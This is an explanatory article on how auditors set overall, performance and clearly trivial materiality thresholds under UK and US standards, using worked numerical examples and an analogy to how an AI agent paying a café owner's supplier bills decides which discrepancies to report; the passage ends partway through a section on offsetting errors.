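# Audit materiality tiers as a model for how AI agents report to people

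## Why do auditors use several thresholds instead of one?

In a financial statement audit, an independent auditor examines an organisation's balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and explanatory notes, then states an opinion on whether they give a true and fair view of its finances. The opinion is that these accounts are right "in all material respects", not that every figure is correct. Before they start work, auditors set numerical thresholds for what counts as material, and in practice they set at least three.

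### Who takes part

In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates audit and issues the national edition of the international auditing standards. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022), the purpose of an audit is to raise intended users' confidence in the accounts. Management, the people with executive responsibility for running the company, prepares the accounts. The audit committee, a group of board members, oversees financial reporting and the audit. The standards also use the term "those charged with governance", which is wider and in the UK includes all the directors. The auditor comes from outside the company. The audit does not relieve UK directors of their collective responsibility for the accounts.

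Auditors do this work for the users of financial statements. The UK Government's *Annex C*, a glossary for a consultation on company reporting, lists the primary users as existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. Most have no way to check the figures themselves.

Auditors provide "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. Most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive, and auditors commonly test samples of transactions instead of every one. The FRC's *Auditor's Statement of Responsibilities (December 2026)* (2026) warns that an audit will not always detect a material error, and that fraud is harder to detect than honest error because it may involve collusion, forgery or deliberate omission. So even an auditor who has done everything properly has to assume that some errors remain undetected in the accounts.

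### Misstatement and materiality

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) defines a misstatement as a difference between how a company reports an item and how the accounting rules require it to be reported, whether the cause is error or fraud. It can be a wrong amount, a wrong classification or a missing disclosure. Some misstatements are mistakes in processing data. Others are matters of opinion, such as an estimate by management that the auditor considers unreasonable, and management may well never accept the auditor's view of these.

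A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions that users base on the accounts. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) applies this test to misstatements "individually or in the aggregate", and most of the difficulty comes from judging them in the aggregate. Auditors consider the needs of users as a group, not those of any one investor with unusual needs. They may assume that users know something about business, will study the accounts with reasonable diligence, and understand that auditors work only to a level of materiality.

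American auditors start from a similar idea. *AS 2105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies, takes its test from the Supreme Court. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Neither test contains a number, and an auditor can't decide how many invoices to check from a phrase like "total mix". The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to express materiality for the accounts as a whole as a specified amount, and UK auditors do the same.

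A small error can still matter if, for example, it hides a breach of a loan agreement or lifts profit just enough to trigger a bonus for the managers who prepared the accounts. The FRC acknowledges that it is not practical for auditors to design tests to find every error that would be material by its nature alone. Auditors therefore use the threshold amounts to guide their search, and use judgement to assess any small errors they find that may matter for other reasons.

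### What goes wrong with one line

Suppose a company has profit before tax of £100m, the size that the FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) used as an illustration when comparing eight audit firms' methods. The auditor sets overall materiality, the amount above which errors could be expected to influence users' decisions, at 5% of that profit, or £5m.

Now suppose the auditor stops there and plans the whole audit around one question: does the company have any single error of £5m or more? Imagine that the accounts contain these four:

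- revenue that the company booked too early, which inflates profit by £1.8m
- overstated stock, £1.4m
- too small an allowance for customers who will not pay, £1.2m
- supplier invoices that nobody recorded, £1.1m

Each of the four errors is well under £5m, so an auditor who looks only for individually material errors could miss them all. But they add up to £5.5m, so the true profit is £94.5m and the accounts are materially wrong by the auditor's own measure.

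Errors in opposite directions sometimes cancel out, but not reliably. The FRC accepts that offsetting may be appropriate within a single account balance or class of transactions, but even then it wants the auditor to consider first whether further undetected errors may exist.

A single threshold also makes no allowance for errors that nobody finds. Suppose the auditor finds £4.6m of smaller errors and management declines to correct any of them. With one threshold at £5m, the accounts pass. But the auditor has checked only part of the company's transactions, and a little over £400,000 of error in the rest, a small amount for a company of this size, would take the true total past the threshold. The FRC says that planning only for individually material errors "leaves no margin for possible undetected misstatements".

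Auditors call the risk that individually small errors are material together aggregation risk. If *U* is the total of errors that management has left uncorrected, *D* the total of errors that the auditor never found and *M* overall materiality, aggregation risk is the probability that *U* + *D* is greater than *M*. A single threshold at *M* tests each error separately, so it does not limit the sum, and the auditor cannot observe *D*.

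### Why not just lower the line?

Keeping one threshold but setting it much lower, at £250,000 for instance, would catch all four errors in the example, but it would be expensive. Auditors have to do more testing to find smaller errors, and the company pays for that testing. When the FRC spoke to 36 audit committee chairs for its 2017 review, it came across one committee whose audit fee went up after it persuaded its auditor to reduce overall materiality.

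The cost objection may be weakening. The same review suggested that materiality might become less important as technology lets auditors examine a larger share of transactions cheaply, though in 2017 the FRC did not think this had happened yet. But even if checking were free, £250,000 would be the wrong threshold for deciding whether the accounts are misleading. An error of £300,000 is 0.3% of this company's profit. Few investors would buy or sell because of it, so an auditor who condemned the accounts over it would be giving them a false alarm.

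A compromise threshold would also fail. Setting it at £3.75m would lead to a more careful search than setting it at £5m, but all four errors in the example would still fall below it and go uncounted. One threshold isn't enough because the auditor has to decide how hard to look, what to write down and whether the final total is tolerable, and these decisions call for different amounts.

### The three amounts

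Auditors therefore set a separate amount for each. For the £100m company they might look like this:

| Threshold | Amount | How the auditor gets there | Its job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | £5m | 5% of profit before tax | To judge whether errors, alone or together, could influence decisions based on the accounts |
| Performance materiality | £3.75m | 75% of overall materiality | To plan and carry out the testing, leaving room for errors that are small or never found |
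| Clearly trivial threshold | £250,000 | 5% of overall materiality | To separate errors that the auditor must collect from those that are normally inconsequential, alone or in aggregate |

The percentages are a matter of judgement, and other auditors would choose differently for the same company.

Auditors use performance materiality early in an audit. According to the FRC, they use it to decide which parts of a business to examine, how large a sample to draw, and whether to investigate a figure that differs from what they expected. They often call the reduction from overall materiality a "haircut". Here it is £1.25m, a margin that the single-line audit lacked. Because the auditor tests as though the limit were £3.75m, fewer errors go undetected, and some can remain without the total exceeding overall materiality. American auditors call the planning amount for individual accounts and disclosures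 "tolerable misstatement". The PCAOB requires them to set it below overall materiality for the same reason.

Performance materiality alone would not have caught the four errors in the example, since each of them is also below £3.75m. More thorough testing makes the auditor more likely to find them, but they count towards the total because of the clearly trivial threshold. Each is above £250,000, so the auditor has to add it to a running list called the schedule of misstatements. If management corrects none of them, the total reaches £5.5m, and the auditor compares that total, rather than each error, with overall materiality. The FRC requires auditors to reconsider their plan even earlier, once the total approaches materiality, because undetected errors could then be enough to push it over.

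The two lower amounts both reduce the risk that small errors add up to a material amount. Auditors use performance materiality to limit the errors they miss, and they list the errors they find above the clearly trivial threshold so that none are forgotten. Twenty errors just under that £250,000 threshold would stay off the list but total nearly £5m, so an auditor may leave an item out only if it is inconsequential both alone and in aggregate.

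Published accounts follow the same pattern. The auditor of Zotefoams, a British foam manufacturer, recently set overall materiality at £1,023,000 (5% of profit before tax), performance materiality at £716,000 (70% of overall materiality) and a "triviality" level at £51,000 (5% of overall materiality). The auditor of NCC Group, a cyber security company, set overall materiality at £3m (1% of revenue) and performance materiality at £2.25m (75% of overall materiality), and agreed to report errors above £150,000 (5% of overall materiality) to the audit committee.

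In some UK audits, investors can look up how much error the auditor was prepared to accept. Under the rules that the FRC describes, auditors who report on key audit matters, the matters of most significance in the audit, must also publish overall materiality and performance materiality in their report and explain the judgements behind them.

### The same choice for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. During a long task, an agent will run into things its principal might want to know about, such as a figure that does not match, an instruction that turned out to be ambiguous, or a mistake of its own that it has since fixed. The simplest reporting rule uses a single threshold. The agent interrupts the principal about anything above it and says nothing about the rest.

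Should an agent have more choices than that? And if so, are the auditor's thresholds a good pattern for them?

Suppose a café owner has an agent pay her supplier bills and tells it to interrupt her about any discrepancy over £200. In the first week, the bakery's invoice is 3p out, the dairy adds an £18 delivery charge to each of its three deliveries although its contract says delivery is free, and the coffee supplier sends the same £640 invoice twice. The agent asks about the coffee and pays the rest without asking. That is right for the coffee and the bakery, but the dairy's charges add up to about £2,800 a year, and no single one will ever reach £200. If the owner lowered the threshold to £10, the agent would interrupt her three times a week about the dairy alone, and she might well start approving whatever it sends without reading it.

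She would probably choose something in between, similar to what auditors do. The agent could ignore the 3p, interrupt her about the duplicate invoice, and put the £18 on a list with a running total. The total could appear in a digest, a periodic summary that she reads when the café is shut.

The café example is easier than most because everything in it has a price. If the agent had instead sent the dairy's contract to the wrong supplier, there would be no obvious amount to compare with £200, and no way to add the mistake to the delivery charges. Auditors face a milder version of this problem. The FRC acknowledges that misstatements that matter because of their nature or circumstances cannot be added together as amounts can, but it still requires auditors to evaluate them collectively. Auditors also have a long list of figures in pounds, whereas items without an amount could make up most of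 the list for many agents.

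## How are overall and performance materiality set?

The 5% and 75% in the example of the £100m company are common choices, but no auditing standard prescribes them. Auditors in the UK and many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing 320 (ISA 320), and auditors of US public companies follow AS 2105. Both standards require auditors to set overall and planning amounts, set lower amounts for any items that users are especially sensitive about, and revise every amount if the facts change. The FRC gives two percentages as examples in the UK edition of ISA 320. The PCAOB gives none in AS 2105, and tells auditors to consider the company's earnings "and other relevant factors".

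The FRC last updated its edition of ISA 320 in September 2025. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international text, plans to revise the standard but will not start until 2027. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) points to a draft for comment in 2028 and a final standard in 2029. The IAASB is also taking comments until 15 December 2026 on changes to three related standards, which cover audit evidence and how auditors respond to risk.

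### Choosing a benchmark

Auditors usually start with a percentage of one figure from the accounts, called the benchmark, and they look for the figure that users of those accounts care about most. For a for-profit business, this is often profit before tax from continuing operations. The FRC also wants auditors to consider how the company is financed, where it is in its life cycle and how much the benchmark moves from year to year. For example, if a company has lenders but no outside shareholders, users of its accounts may care more about its assets than its earnings. The main users of a public body's accounts are often legislators and regulators, and its auditor may choose total cost as the benchmark.

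Profit is an awkward benchmark because it can fall close to zero while the business stays the same size. *Materiality in the audit of financial statements*, a guide for auditors from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives the example of a company with revenue of £13.6m but profit before tax of only £161,000. Setting materiality at 5% of profit would give about £8,000, which is tiny for a business of this size, so the auditor uses revenue instead. In previous years the auditor set materiality at 1.5% of revenue, which would now come to £204,000, more than the company's entire profit. Because profit has fallen and one-off orders have inflated this year's revenue, the auditor lowers the percentage to 1% and settles on £140,000.

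That is still 87% of the year's profit, and an investor might well care about an error of that size. The ICAEW accepts that it seems reasonable to treat any error that turns a profit into a loss as material. But an auditor who applied that rule strictly to a multi-billion-pound business that had roughly broken even would set materiality very low. Both £8,000 and £140,000 come from defensible benchmarks, though the second is about 17 times the first.

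Auditors can also adjust the profit figure before taking a percentage. ISA 320 permits a "normalised" profit when something exceptional has pushed the actual figure up or down, and some auditors average several years. This lets them raise materiality, since adding a cost back to profit increases the figure they take 5% of. In a 2013 review of 26 audits at the six largest firms, the FRC found auditors adding back the amortisation of brands and goodwill, a cost that recurs every year, and in one audit the losses of a subsidiary. In over a third of the audits, the directors had not named the benchmark as a key financial indicator, and none of the files explained why it was used.

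By 2017 investors had told the FRC that they often add back costs like amortisation themselves. The FRC accepted that a recurring adjustment can be right if it brings the benchmark closer to what users look at and the auditor explains it. It still objected to auditors treating asset write-downs as exceptional when the company had a different one every year.

### Choosing a percentage

The percentage depends on the benchmark, because revenue is normally much larger than profit. The two examples in ISA 320 are 5% of profit before tax for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation. Audit firms turn this into ranges for their staff, and in its 2017 review the FRC compared the ranges at eight firms, which it labelled A to H. These are the ranges for public interest entities, which in the UK means listed companies, banks and insurers:

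| Firm | Profit before tax | Revenue or expenses | Net assets or equity | Performance materiality (share of overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5–10% | 0.8–5% | 0–3% | up to 70% |
| B | 3–5% | 0.25–2% | 0.5–2% | 40–75% |
| C | 5–8% | 0.5–1% | 1–2% | 50% or 75% |
| D | 3–5% | 0.5–1% | 3–5% | 50–75% |
| E | 5–10% | 0.5–2% | 1–5% | 50–80% |
| F | up to 5% | up to 1% | up to 1% | 50% or 75% |
| G | 3–10% | 0.5–2% | 2–5% | 50–75% |
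| H | 5–10% | 0.5–2% | 3–5% | 40–75% |

For a company with a profit of £100m, overall materiality could be between £3m and £10m, or less at firm F, which has no minimum. Firms B, D and F could not go above £5m, which is the lowest amount that A, C, E and H would normally allow. So two auditors following their own firms' guidance on the same accounts could differ by a factor of three on how large an error has to be before it matters.

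Net assets produce an even wider range. The FRC gave its example company net assets of £500m and reported that materiality could be as low as £1m or as high as £25m. The upper figure is 5% of net assets, the maximum at four of the firms. The lower figure is harder to explain because it is 0.2% of net assets, while the smallest minimum above zero in the table is 0.5%, or £2.5m. Only firm A, whose range starts at zero, and firm F could go below that. The FRC used an AI tool to convert the review for its website and warns that nobody has checked the result, so some of these figures may contain conversion errors. The broader finding doesn't depend on them, since the FRC's press release for the review, *Investors welcome auditor transparency on materiality and seek improved explanation* (2017), also reported that firms' methods can lead to "very different thresholds".

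In practice, the percentages auditors use vary less than these ranges suggest. The FRC reviewed the four largest firms' published audit reports on companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large UK listed companies, and found that 5% was the most common percentage of profit. Investors told the FRC that they typically expected 5% at most. Some auditors had also become more cautious. In 2013 the FRC found that most of the audits it reviewed used the highest materiality their firm allowed, regardless of the risks. By 2017 the firm it had considered the most aggressive was using less than 5% in about half of its profit-based audits.

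But auditors can also follow a customary percentage without much thought. The FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* (2026) summarises discussions about audits of smaller companies. Many participants thought the 2017 ranges, which the FRC had collected in a review of larger companies, had become a standard that auditors were afraid to depart from, partly because they expected criticism from inspectors. The participants thought a higher amount might suit a privately owned company with no outside lenders, and a lower one might suit a company close to breaching its loan terms. Some saw a risk that another FRC review would entrench the ranges further. Auditors have an interest in thresholds that let them do less testing, and the FRC stresses that the summary is not its official view. Still, ranges drawn from large listed companies are a poor guide to which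 errors would matter to the owner of a small one.

More recently, researchers at the universities of Portsmouth, Southampton and Brunel analysed 396 auditor's reports from 2021 for the FRC. The reports covered FTSE 350 companies and large companies on AIM, London's market for smaller and growing businesses. The FRC's *Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits* shows that adjusted profit was the benchmark in 46% of reports on FTSE 100 companies, the largest in the FTSE 350. Auditors of large AIM companies most often chose unadjusted profit before tax (32%). Equity was the benchmark for 27% of FTSE 250 companies, the next largest, many of which are investment vehicles.

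Both kinds of profit benchmark had become less common since 2015 and 2016, and equity had become more common. More auditors also cited several benchmarks to justify a single materiality amount, though most of those reports came from one firm.

### Sensitive items

Errors in some items matter to users even when they are far below overall materiality. The FRC's examples are directors' pay, research costs at a pharmaceutical company, and transactions with related parties, such as a director's own business. The auditor has to set a separate, lower materiality level for each such item, and a performance materiality below that level. The PCAOB has a similar rule, and notes that investors may care about smaller errors where there is a conflict of interest.

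Auditors can set materiality for particular transactions far below the overall figure. In the ICAEW example, overall materiality is £140,000, but the auditor sets materiality for transactions with related individuals at £5,000 and performance materiality for them at £4,000. The auditor still uses a numerical threshold for these transactions, but because it is lower, examines them much more closely than the rest of the accounts.

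### When the facts change

Auditors often set materiality before the year has ended, using a forecast. Suppose the company with a forecast profit of £100m makes only £70m. Overall materiality at 5% falls from £5m to £3.5m, and performance materiality at 75% falls from £3.75m to about £2.6m. The auditor has been planning tests around £3.75m, which is now higher than overall materiality. Some of the finished tests may have been too coarse to find an error that is material on its own.

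ISA 320 requires auditors to revise overall materiality if they learn something that would have led them to choose a different amount at the start. If the new amount is lower, they must decide whether performance materiality and the remaining tests are still adequate. The FRC gives the example of a company that decides during the audit to dispose of a major part of its business. The PCAOB adds changes in the law and important new contracts, if they alter what investors pay attention to. The ICAEW points out that correcting a large error may also change the profit on which the auditor based materiality, which can lower the threshold for all other errors.

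The rule on revising materiality is hardest to follow when results are bad, because the auditor then has to do extra work late in the audit. In 2013 the FRC found that auditors did not always properly consider revising materiality when results came in well below forecast. ISA 320 requires auditors to at least record each amount, the reasons for it and any change, so a reviewer can see whether they reconsidered.

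### What widens the margin

Overall materiality depends on what users care about, and the auditor sets performance materiality below it by a margin that depends on how much error they expect. The ICAEW compares two companies in the same industry with similar revenue, assets and shareholders, so overall materiality should be about the same for both. One has strong controls, the checks that a company runs on its own records, and its auditor expects no corrections. The other has weak controls and its auditor expects many corrections, so its performance materiality should be lower. Auditors typically set performance materiality at 75% of overall materiality when the risk is low and 50% when it is high, which is £3.75m and £2.5m for the £100m company.

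Past errors also widen the margin between overall and performance materiality. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature, cause and amount of the errors they accumulated in earlier audits. In 2017 the FRC argued that a large number of errors, corrected or not, is evidence about a company's controls and may mean that the auditor's original margin was too small. Yet firms that required a technical consultation when uncorrected errors were high did not require one when corrected errors were high.

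A first-year audit is riskier because the auditor does not yet know the company. Three of the eight firms advised their staff to lower performance materiality in the first year, which the FRC considered good practice. Staff changes at the company can have a similar effect. In the ICAEW example, changes among the accounting staff led the auditor to rate the audit as medium risk and set performance materiality at 65% of overall materiality, or about £90,000, down from £140,000 the year before. Overall materiality fell by 26% because the auditor lowered the benchmark percentage, and performance materiality fell by 36% because the auditor also widened the margin between the two.

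Performance materiality can directly affect how much work an auditor does. The ICAEW gives the example of an auditor reviewing prepayments, the bills a company has paid in advance, with overall materiality of £140,000 and performance materiality of £105,000. If prepayments total £90,000, the auditor can leave them unchecked. At £120,000, the auditor would probably compare the total with what they expected. At £250,000, they might test a sample of individual payments. If performance materiality were £70,000, the £90,000 balance would need checking too.

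In the 2021 reports, auditors most often set performance materiality at 75% of overall materiality. The FRC noted that one firm used 50% in over a third of its sampled reports. A wide gap between the two figures may therefore reflect the firm's usual practice as well as the company's weaknesses, and an investor needs the auditor's explanation to tell which. Every report on a FTSE 100 company described the judgements behind the performance materiality figure, compared with 82% of reports on large AIM companies.

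### How much protection the margin gives

The FRC and the PCAOB both want auditors to reduce aggregation risk to "an appropriately low level", but neither says what probability that means. A simple model gives a rough idea of the probabilities involved.

Suppose overall materiality is £5m and the accounts have ten areas, such as revenue, stock and wages, each of which contains an undetected error. Assume each error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of £1m and a mean of zero, so that overstatements and understatements are equally likely. The error in any one area is then less than £1m in either direction about two-thirds of the time. An error of £5m in a single area would be extraordinarily rare.

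For *n* areas with standard deviation *σ* and correlation *ρ* between each pair of errors, the standard deviation of the total is

*σ* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the total has a standard deviation of √10 × £1m, or £3.16m. It exceeds £5m in either direction about 11% of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation rises to £7.4m and the total exceeds £5m in either direction about half the time.

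If an auditor works to 75% of overall materiality, and this shrinks each undetected error by a quarter, then working to 50% would halve each error.

| The auditor works to | Standard deviation per area | Chance that the total exceeds £5m, independent errors | Same chance, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of overall materiality | £1m | 11% | 50% |
| 75% | £0.75m | 3.5% | 37% |
| 50% | £0.5m | 0.2% | 18% |

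If errors in different areas are independent, the usual reduction of a quarter from overall to performance materiality cuts the risk by more than two-thirds, because the errors partly cancel and their total was near the limit only in unusual cases. If the errors are correlated, the same reduction cuts the risk by only about a quarter. To bring the risk down to 3.5% in that case, the auditor would have to set performance materiality at about 32% of overall materiality, which is below every minimum that the eight firms gave the FRC.

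Errors become correlated when they share a cause. A company may apply the same wrong reading of an accounting rule to several kinds of contract, or a finance director who needs to hit a profit target may push every estimate in the same direction. In the café example, one wrong setting in the dairy's billing could have produced all of the delivery charges, and they never cancelled out. An AI agent that misunderstands an instruction and applies it to hundreds of files would have the same problem.

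Assuming a zero mean also favours the auditor. If independent errors overstate profit by an average of just £300,000 per area, the 11% in the first row becomes about 27%. The model also leaves out uncorrected errors, which use up part of the £5m. Working to 75% will not reliably shrink undetected errors by exactly a quarter, because the reduction depends heavily on what the auditor tests and how. The percentages are therefore illustrations, not estimates for real audits. The gap between the two right-hand columns is more useful. It shows that an auditor who suspects a common cause needs to investigate it, because slightly lowering the threshold will not help much.

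### Groups of companies

Audits of a parent company and its subsidiaries, known as components, follow ISA 600 (Revised). The UK edition applies to accounting periods that began on or after 15 December 2023, according to ICAEW's *Audit and reporting updates September 2025* (2025). When auditors test an item separately in several components, they must set a component performance materiality for each one, and it must be lower than performance materiality for the group.

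Aggregation risk also arises across subsidiaries, so auditors should set materiality for each component below materiality for the group. In 2017 the FRC found an audit in which the team had set materiality for a component as high as for the group, and told the firm that this was inappropriate. The PCAOB likewise requires tolerable misstatement at each location to be below materiality for the company as a whole.

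However, the component amounts may add up to more than the group amount, because errors in separate companies can offset each other. Investors at an FRC round table in 2017 were surprised to learn that every firm's guidance allowed this for component materiality.

If a group with five equal subsidiaries has performance materiality of £3.75m, an equal split would give each subsidiary £750,000. But if undetected errors in the subsidiaries are independent and grow in proportion to the amount the auditor works to, the standard deviation of their total is only √5, or about 2.2, times that of one subsidiary's error. The auditor could therefore work to about £1.68m in each subsidiary, or £8.4m in total, and leave the group with the same spread of error as a single company tested to £3.75m. Working to £750,000 in each would require much more testing to guard against all five subsidiaries being wrong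 in the same direction.

Errors in the five subsidiaries can be correlated, for instance if they all use the same accounting system. With a correlation of 0.5, the amount for each subsidiary falls to about £970,000 and the sum to £4.8m. With perfect correlation, the amount for each falls to £750,000, so dividing the group amount equally among them is correct.

Of the eight firms that the FRC compared, two gave ranges for component materiality (50–95% and 60–90%), three calculated it from the component's size and risk, and three left it to the auditor's judgement. Participants in the FRC's 2026 discussions said that firms now generally use a standard table of multipliers to cap the total across components, though some firms' methods still lack one. If a multiplier depended only on the number of components, it would allow the same total for five subsidiaries with separate finance teams as for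 five that share a team, so the auditor would still have to lower the amounts for those that share a team.

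## What is clearly trivial, and what must be recorded?

Performance materiality determines how closely an auditor looks for errors. Once auditors find an error, they nearly always have to record it. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), or ISA 450, requires auditors to accumulate (enter on the schedule of misstatements) every misstatement they identify "other than those that are clearly trivial". The PCAOB's *AS 2810* has almost the same rule for audits of US public companies.

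### The clearly trivial test

Under ISA 450, an error is clearly trivial only if it is of a "wholly different (smaller) order of magnitude" from a material one, or of a wholly different nature. It must also be inconsequential by any criterion of size, nature or circumstances, both alone and together with other such errors. If there is any doubt, the auditor records the error on the schedule.

Both standards state that "clearly trivial" does not mean "not material". At the £100m company, a £2m error is well below the overall materiality of £5m but far too large to leave off the schedule, because three such errors would together be material.

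The doubt rule makes sense because leaving off an error that matters is much worse than recording one that doesn't. If the auditor leaves an error off, it is missing from the total and nobody is likely to look at it again, whereas an unnecessary entry only adds a line to the schedule.

Auditors may set an amount below which errors are clearly trivial, but neither standard requires them to. The PCAOB says the amount should be low enough that errors below it would not be material even when combined with other errors, including undetected ones. Setting the amount therefore involves a prediction, which auditors do not normally test because they do not add up the errors they discard. An auditor who keeps discarding errors of £200,000 should probably suspect that the threshold is too high.

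All eight firms in the FRC's 2017 review put the clearly trivial threshold at 0–5% of overall materiality. This was the only range they agreed on, but the thresholds in pounds could still vary widely because overall materiality could differ so much. At 5%, the threshold is £150,000 for an auditor who sets overall materiality at £3m, and £500,000 for one who sets it at £10m. The FRC also found that audit teams could exceed their firm's guidance on the threshold without consulting its technical department.

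The threshold should also fall if overall materiality does. In the earlier example, where profit came in at £70m, it would drop from £250,000 to £175,000. An error of £200,000 that the auditor discarded months earlier would then belong on the schedule, but it can be added only if someone remembers it.

A threshold amount only tests size, so an error below it still goes on the schedule if its nature or circumstances make it more than trivial. Some errors have no amount. For example, a mining company might write down the value of a mine without telling investors that demand for the metal has been falling for years. The FRC suggests considering whether errors in such disclosures are persistent, or whether several concern the same matter and could together change how readers understand it.

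### Factual, judgmental and projected misstatements

ISA 450 suggests sorting misstatements into three types, which differ in how sure the auditor can be about them:

- Factual misstatements are those about which there is no doubt, such as a January sale that the company booked in December.
- Judgmental misstatements arise when the auditor considers management's judgement unreasonable or its accounting policy inappropriate.
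- Projected misstatements are the auditor's best estimate of the error in a whole population of items, based on the errors in a sample.

A judgmental misstatement is harder to measure, because there may be a range of reasonable answers. Suppose the company sets aside £6m for customers who will not pay, and the auditor thinks anything from £8.6m to £11m would be reasonable. The PCAOB tells American auditors to measure from the nearest end of the range, which gives a misstatement of £2.6m. Measuring from the middle, £9.8m, would give £3.8m. The rule favours management because it treats every amount in the range as acceptable.

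If the company had set aside £8.7m, there would ordinarily be no misstatement to record, even if the auditor's own best estimate was £9.8m. But management could choose the most flattering reasonable figure for every estimate, and none of them would appear on the schedule. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to consider whether estimates that are individually reasonable all push earnings in the same direction. If the auditors find bias, they must evaluate its effect together with the uncorrected misstatements.

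### From a sample to a population

Suppose the company has sales invoices worth £60m. The auditor tests a sample worth £1.2m and finds that it overstates sales by £6,000. That is only about one-fortieth of the clearly trivial threshold, but it isn't safe to ignore. The sample covers just 2% of the invoices by value, and the auditor has no reason to think that the other 98% are any better.

Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the standard on sampling, auditors must project the errors they find in a sample to the population it came from. Here the error rate is 0.5%, so the projected misstatement is

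£6,000 ÷ £1.2m × £60m = £300,000

This is over the £250,000 threshold, and it goes on the schedule.

This calculation is called the ratio method. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), which compared seven large audit firms, also describes a difference method, in which auditors multiply the average error per item by the number of items. All seven firms required one of these two methods, except for samples drawn with a specialised technique called monetary unit sampling.

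The choice of method can determine whether an error reaches the schedule. If the £1.2m sample contains 100 invoices and the £60m population contains 4,000, the average error is £60 per invoice and the difference method gives £240,000, just under the threshold. The results differ because the sampled invoices are smaller than average. Since two reasonable methods give results on opposite sides of the threshold, the doubt rule favours recording the error.

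Projection also depends on how the auditor chose the sample. An auditor who sampled only the largest invoices can project the error only to those, and needs other evidence about the rest. The FRC found several audits in which the paperwork described a sample as random but the team had picked it "haphazardly", meaning without a structured technique. People who choose items this way can favour some kinds without realising it, which makes the projection less reliable.

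Management can easily correct the £6,000, because the auditor can point to the invoices. The other £294,000 is harder to correct, since nobody knows which invoices are wrong, and the FRC accepts that a projection may not be precise enough to enter in the accounts. The auditor can instead ask management to go through the population, find the cause and work out the actual error. The auditor must then test further to see whether any misstatements remain.

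The FRC lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly, one that does not represent the rest of the population, only in "extremely rare circumstances". If management says the £6,000 was a one-off typing mistake, auditors must do additional work and reach a high degree of certainty before treating it as an anomaly. They may then leave the error out of the projection, but they must still count the £6,000 itself if management does not correct it.

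### A worked schedule

By the end of the audit, the auditor of the £100m company has found five misstatements that belong on the schedule. Each overstates profit, and management has not yet corrected any of them.

| Misstatement | Type | Profit overstated by | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off error: sales booked a year too early | Factual | £0.40m | £0.40m |
| Errors in sales invoices, projected from the sample | Projected | £0.30m | £0.70m |
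| Estimate: too little set aside for customers who will not pay | Judgmental | £2.60m | £3.30m |
| Payment to a director's relative, missing from expenses | Factual | £0.06m | £3.36m |
| Valuation error: stock priced too high | Factual | £0.90m | £4.26m |

The auditor also found a £90,000 payment from one customer that the company had posted to another customer's account, and left it off the list. The total that customers owe is still correct, and the amount is below the clearly trivial threshold. The auditor should still ask how it happened, because the FRC warns that such mispostings can be relevant to the risk of fraud or to the allowance for customers who will not pay. Here the auditor found an innocent explanation and no effect on the allowance.

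The payment to the director's relative is smaller, at £60,000, but the auditor records it because of its nature. Investors may want to know whether a director's family is receiving the company's money, and why the payment is missing from the accounts. If the auditor had set a separate materiality level of £50,000 for such transactions, the payment would exceed it, even though it is only 1.2% of overall materiality.

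The three factual misstatements come to £1.36m, less than a third of the total. Most of the rest is an estimate that management may dispute. The PCAOB still requires auditors to accumulate their best estimate of the total misstatement in the accounts they have tested, including projections and unreasonable estimates. An auditor who counted only the factual misstatements would think the company was comfortably within the £5m limit.

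An error that management corrects stays on the schedule, marked as corrected. Under ISA 450, the auditor's files must also show the clearly trivial amount and the auditor's conclusion, with reasons, on whether the uncorrected misstatements are material. A reviewer can then check the auditor's reasoning about every entry, but errors below the clearly trivial amount may not be recorded.

### When the total approaches materiality

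Each of the five misstatements is far below £5m, but together they come to £4.26m, which leaves only £0.74m for errors the auditor has not found. In the earlier model of ten areas with independent errors, tested to 75% of overall materiality, undetected errors would exceed £0.74m about 38% of the time.

Auditors have to reconsider their plan when the total is this close to materiality, though neither standard gives a percentage at which this duty begins. Some firms in the FRC's 2017 review required a technical consultation when uncorrected errors came near performance materiality. Performance materiality for this company is £3.75m, so the last entry on the schedule would have taken the total past it.

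If the remaining risk is too high, the PCAOB gives auditors a choice between doing more work and making sure that management has corrected enough of the errors. More testing will not reduce the known £4.26m, and may add to it, but it reduces the uncertainty about undetected errors. If management corrects the three factual misstatements, the known total falls to £2.90m and the room for undetected errors grows to £2.10m. In the same model, the chance of exceeding the limit falls to about 19%.

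Auditors must also recheck materiality against the company's actual results before they judge the uncorrected misstatements. If profit had been £80m, the limit would be £4m, and the same £4.26m would be material.

### Errors are rarely isolated

Auditors may also have to change their plan while the total of the errors found is still low. ISA 450 requires them to consider this whenever the nature of an error, or the way it arose, suggests there may be others that could make the total material. The PCAOB says that an auditor "cannot assume that an instance of error or fraud is an isolated occurrence".

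The £0.40m cut-off error might have come from a clerk entering the wrong date on one large order, in which case the auditor might need to do little more. But if the warehouse software records every sale when the customer places the order instead of when the goods leave, every order placed before the year end and shipped after it is suspect, at every warehouse that uses the software. The schedule shows the same amount in both cases, so the auditor has to find the cause. When errors share a feature, such as a location, product line or time of year, the FRC suggests that auditors may identify every item with that feature and extend their testing to all of them.

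### Limits on offsetting

All five misstatements on the schedule overstate profit, which makes them easy to add. Management would like to find errors that understate it. Suppose it tells the auditor that it has set aside £1m too much for warranty repairs. If the auditor accepts this, the net total drops to £3.26m.

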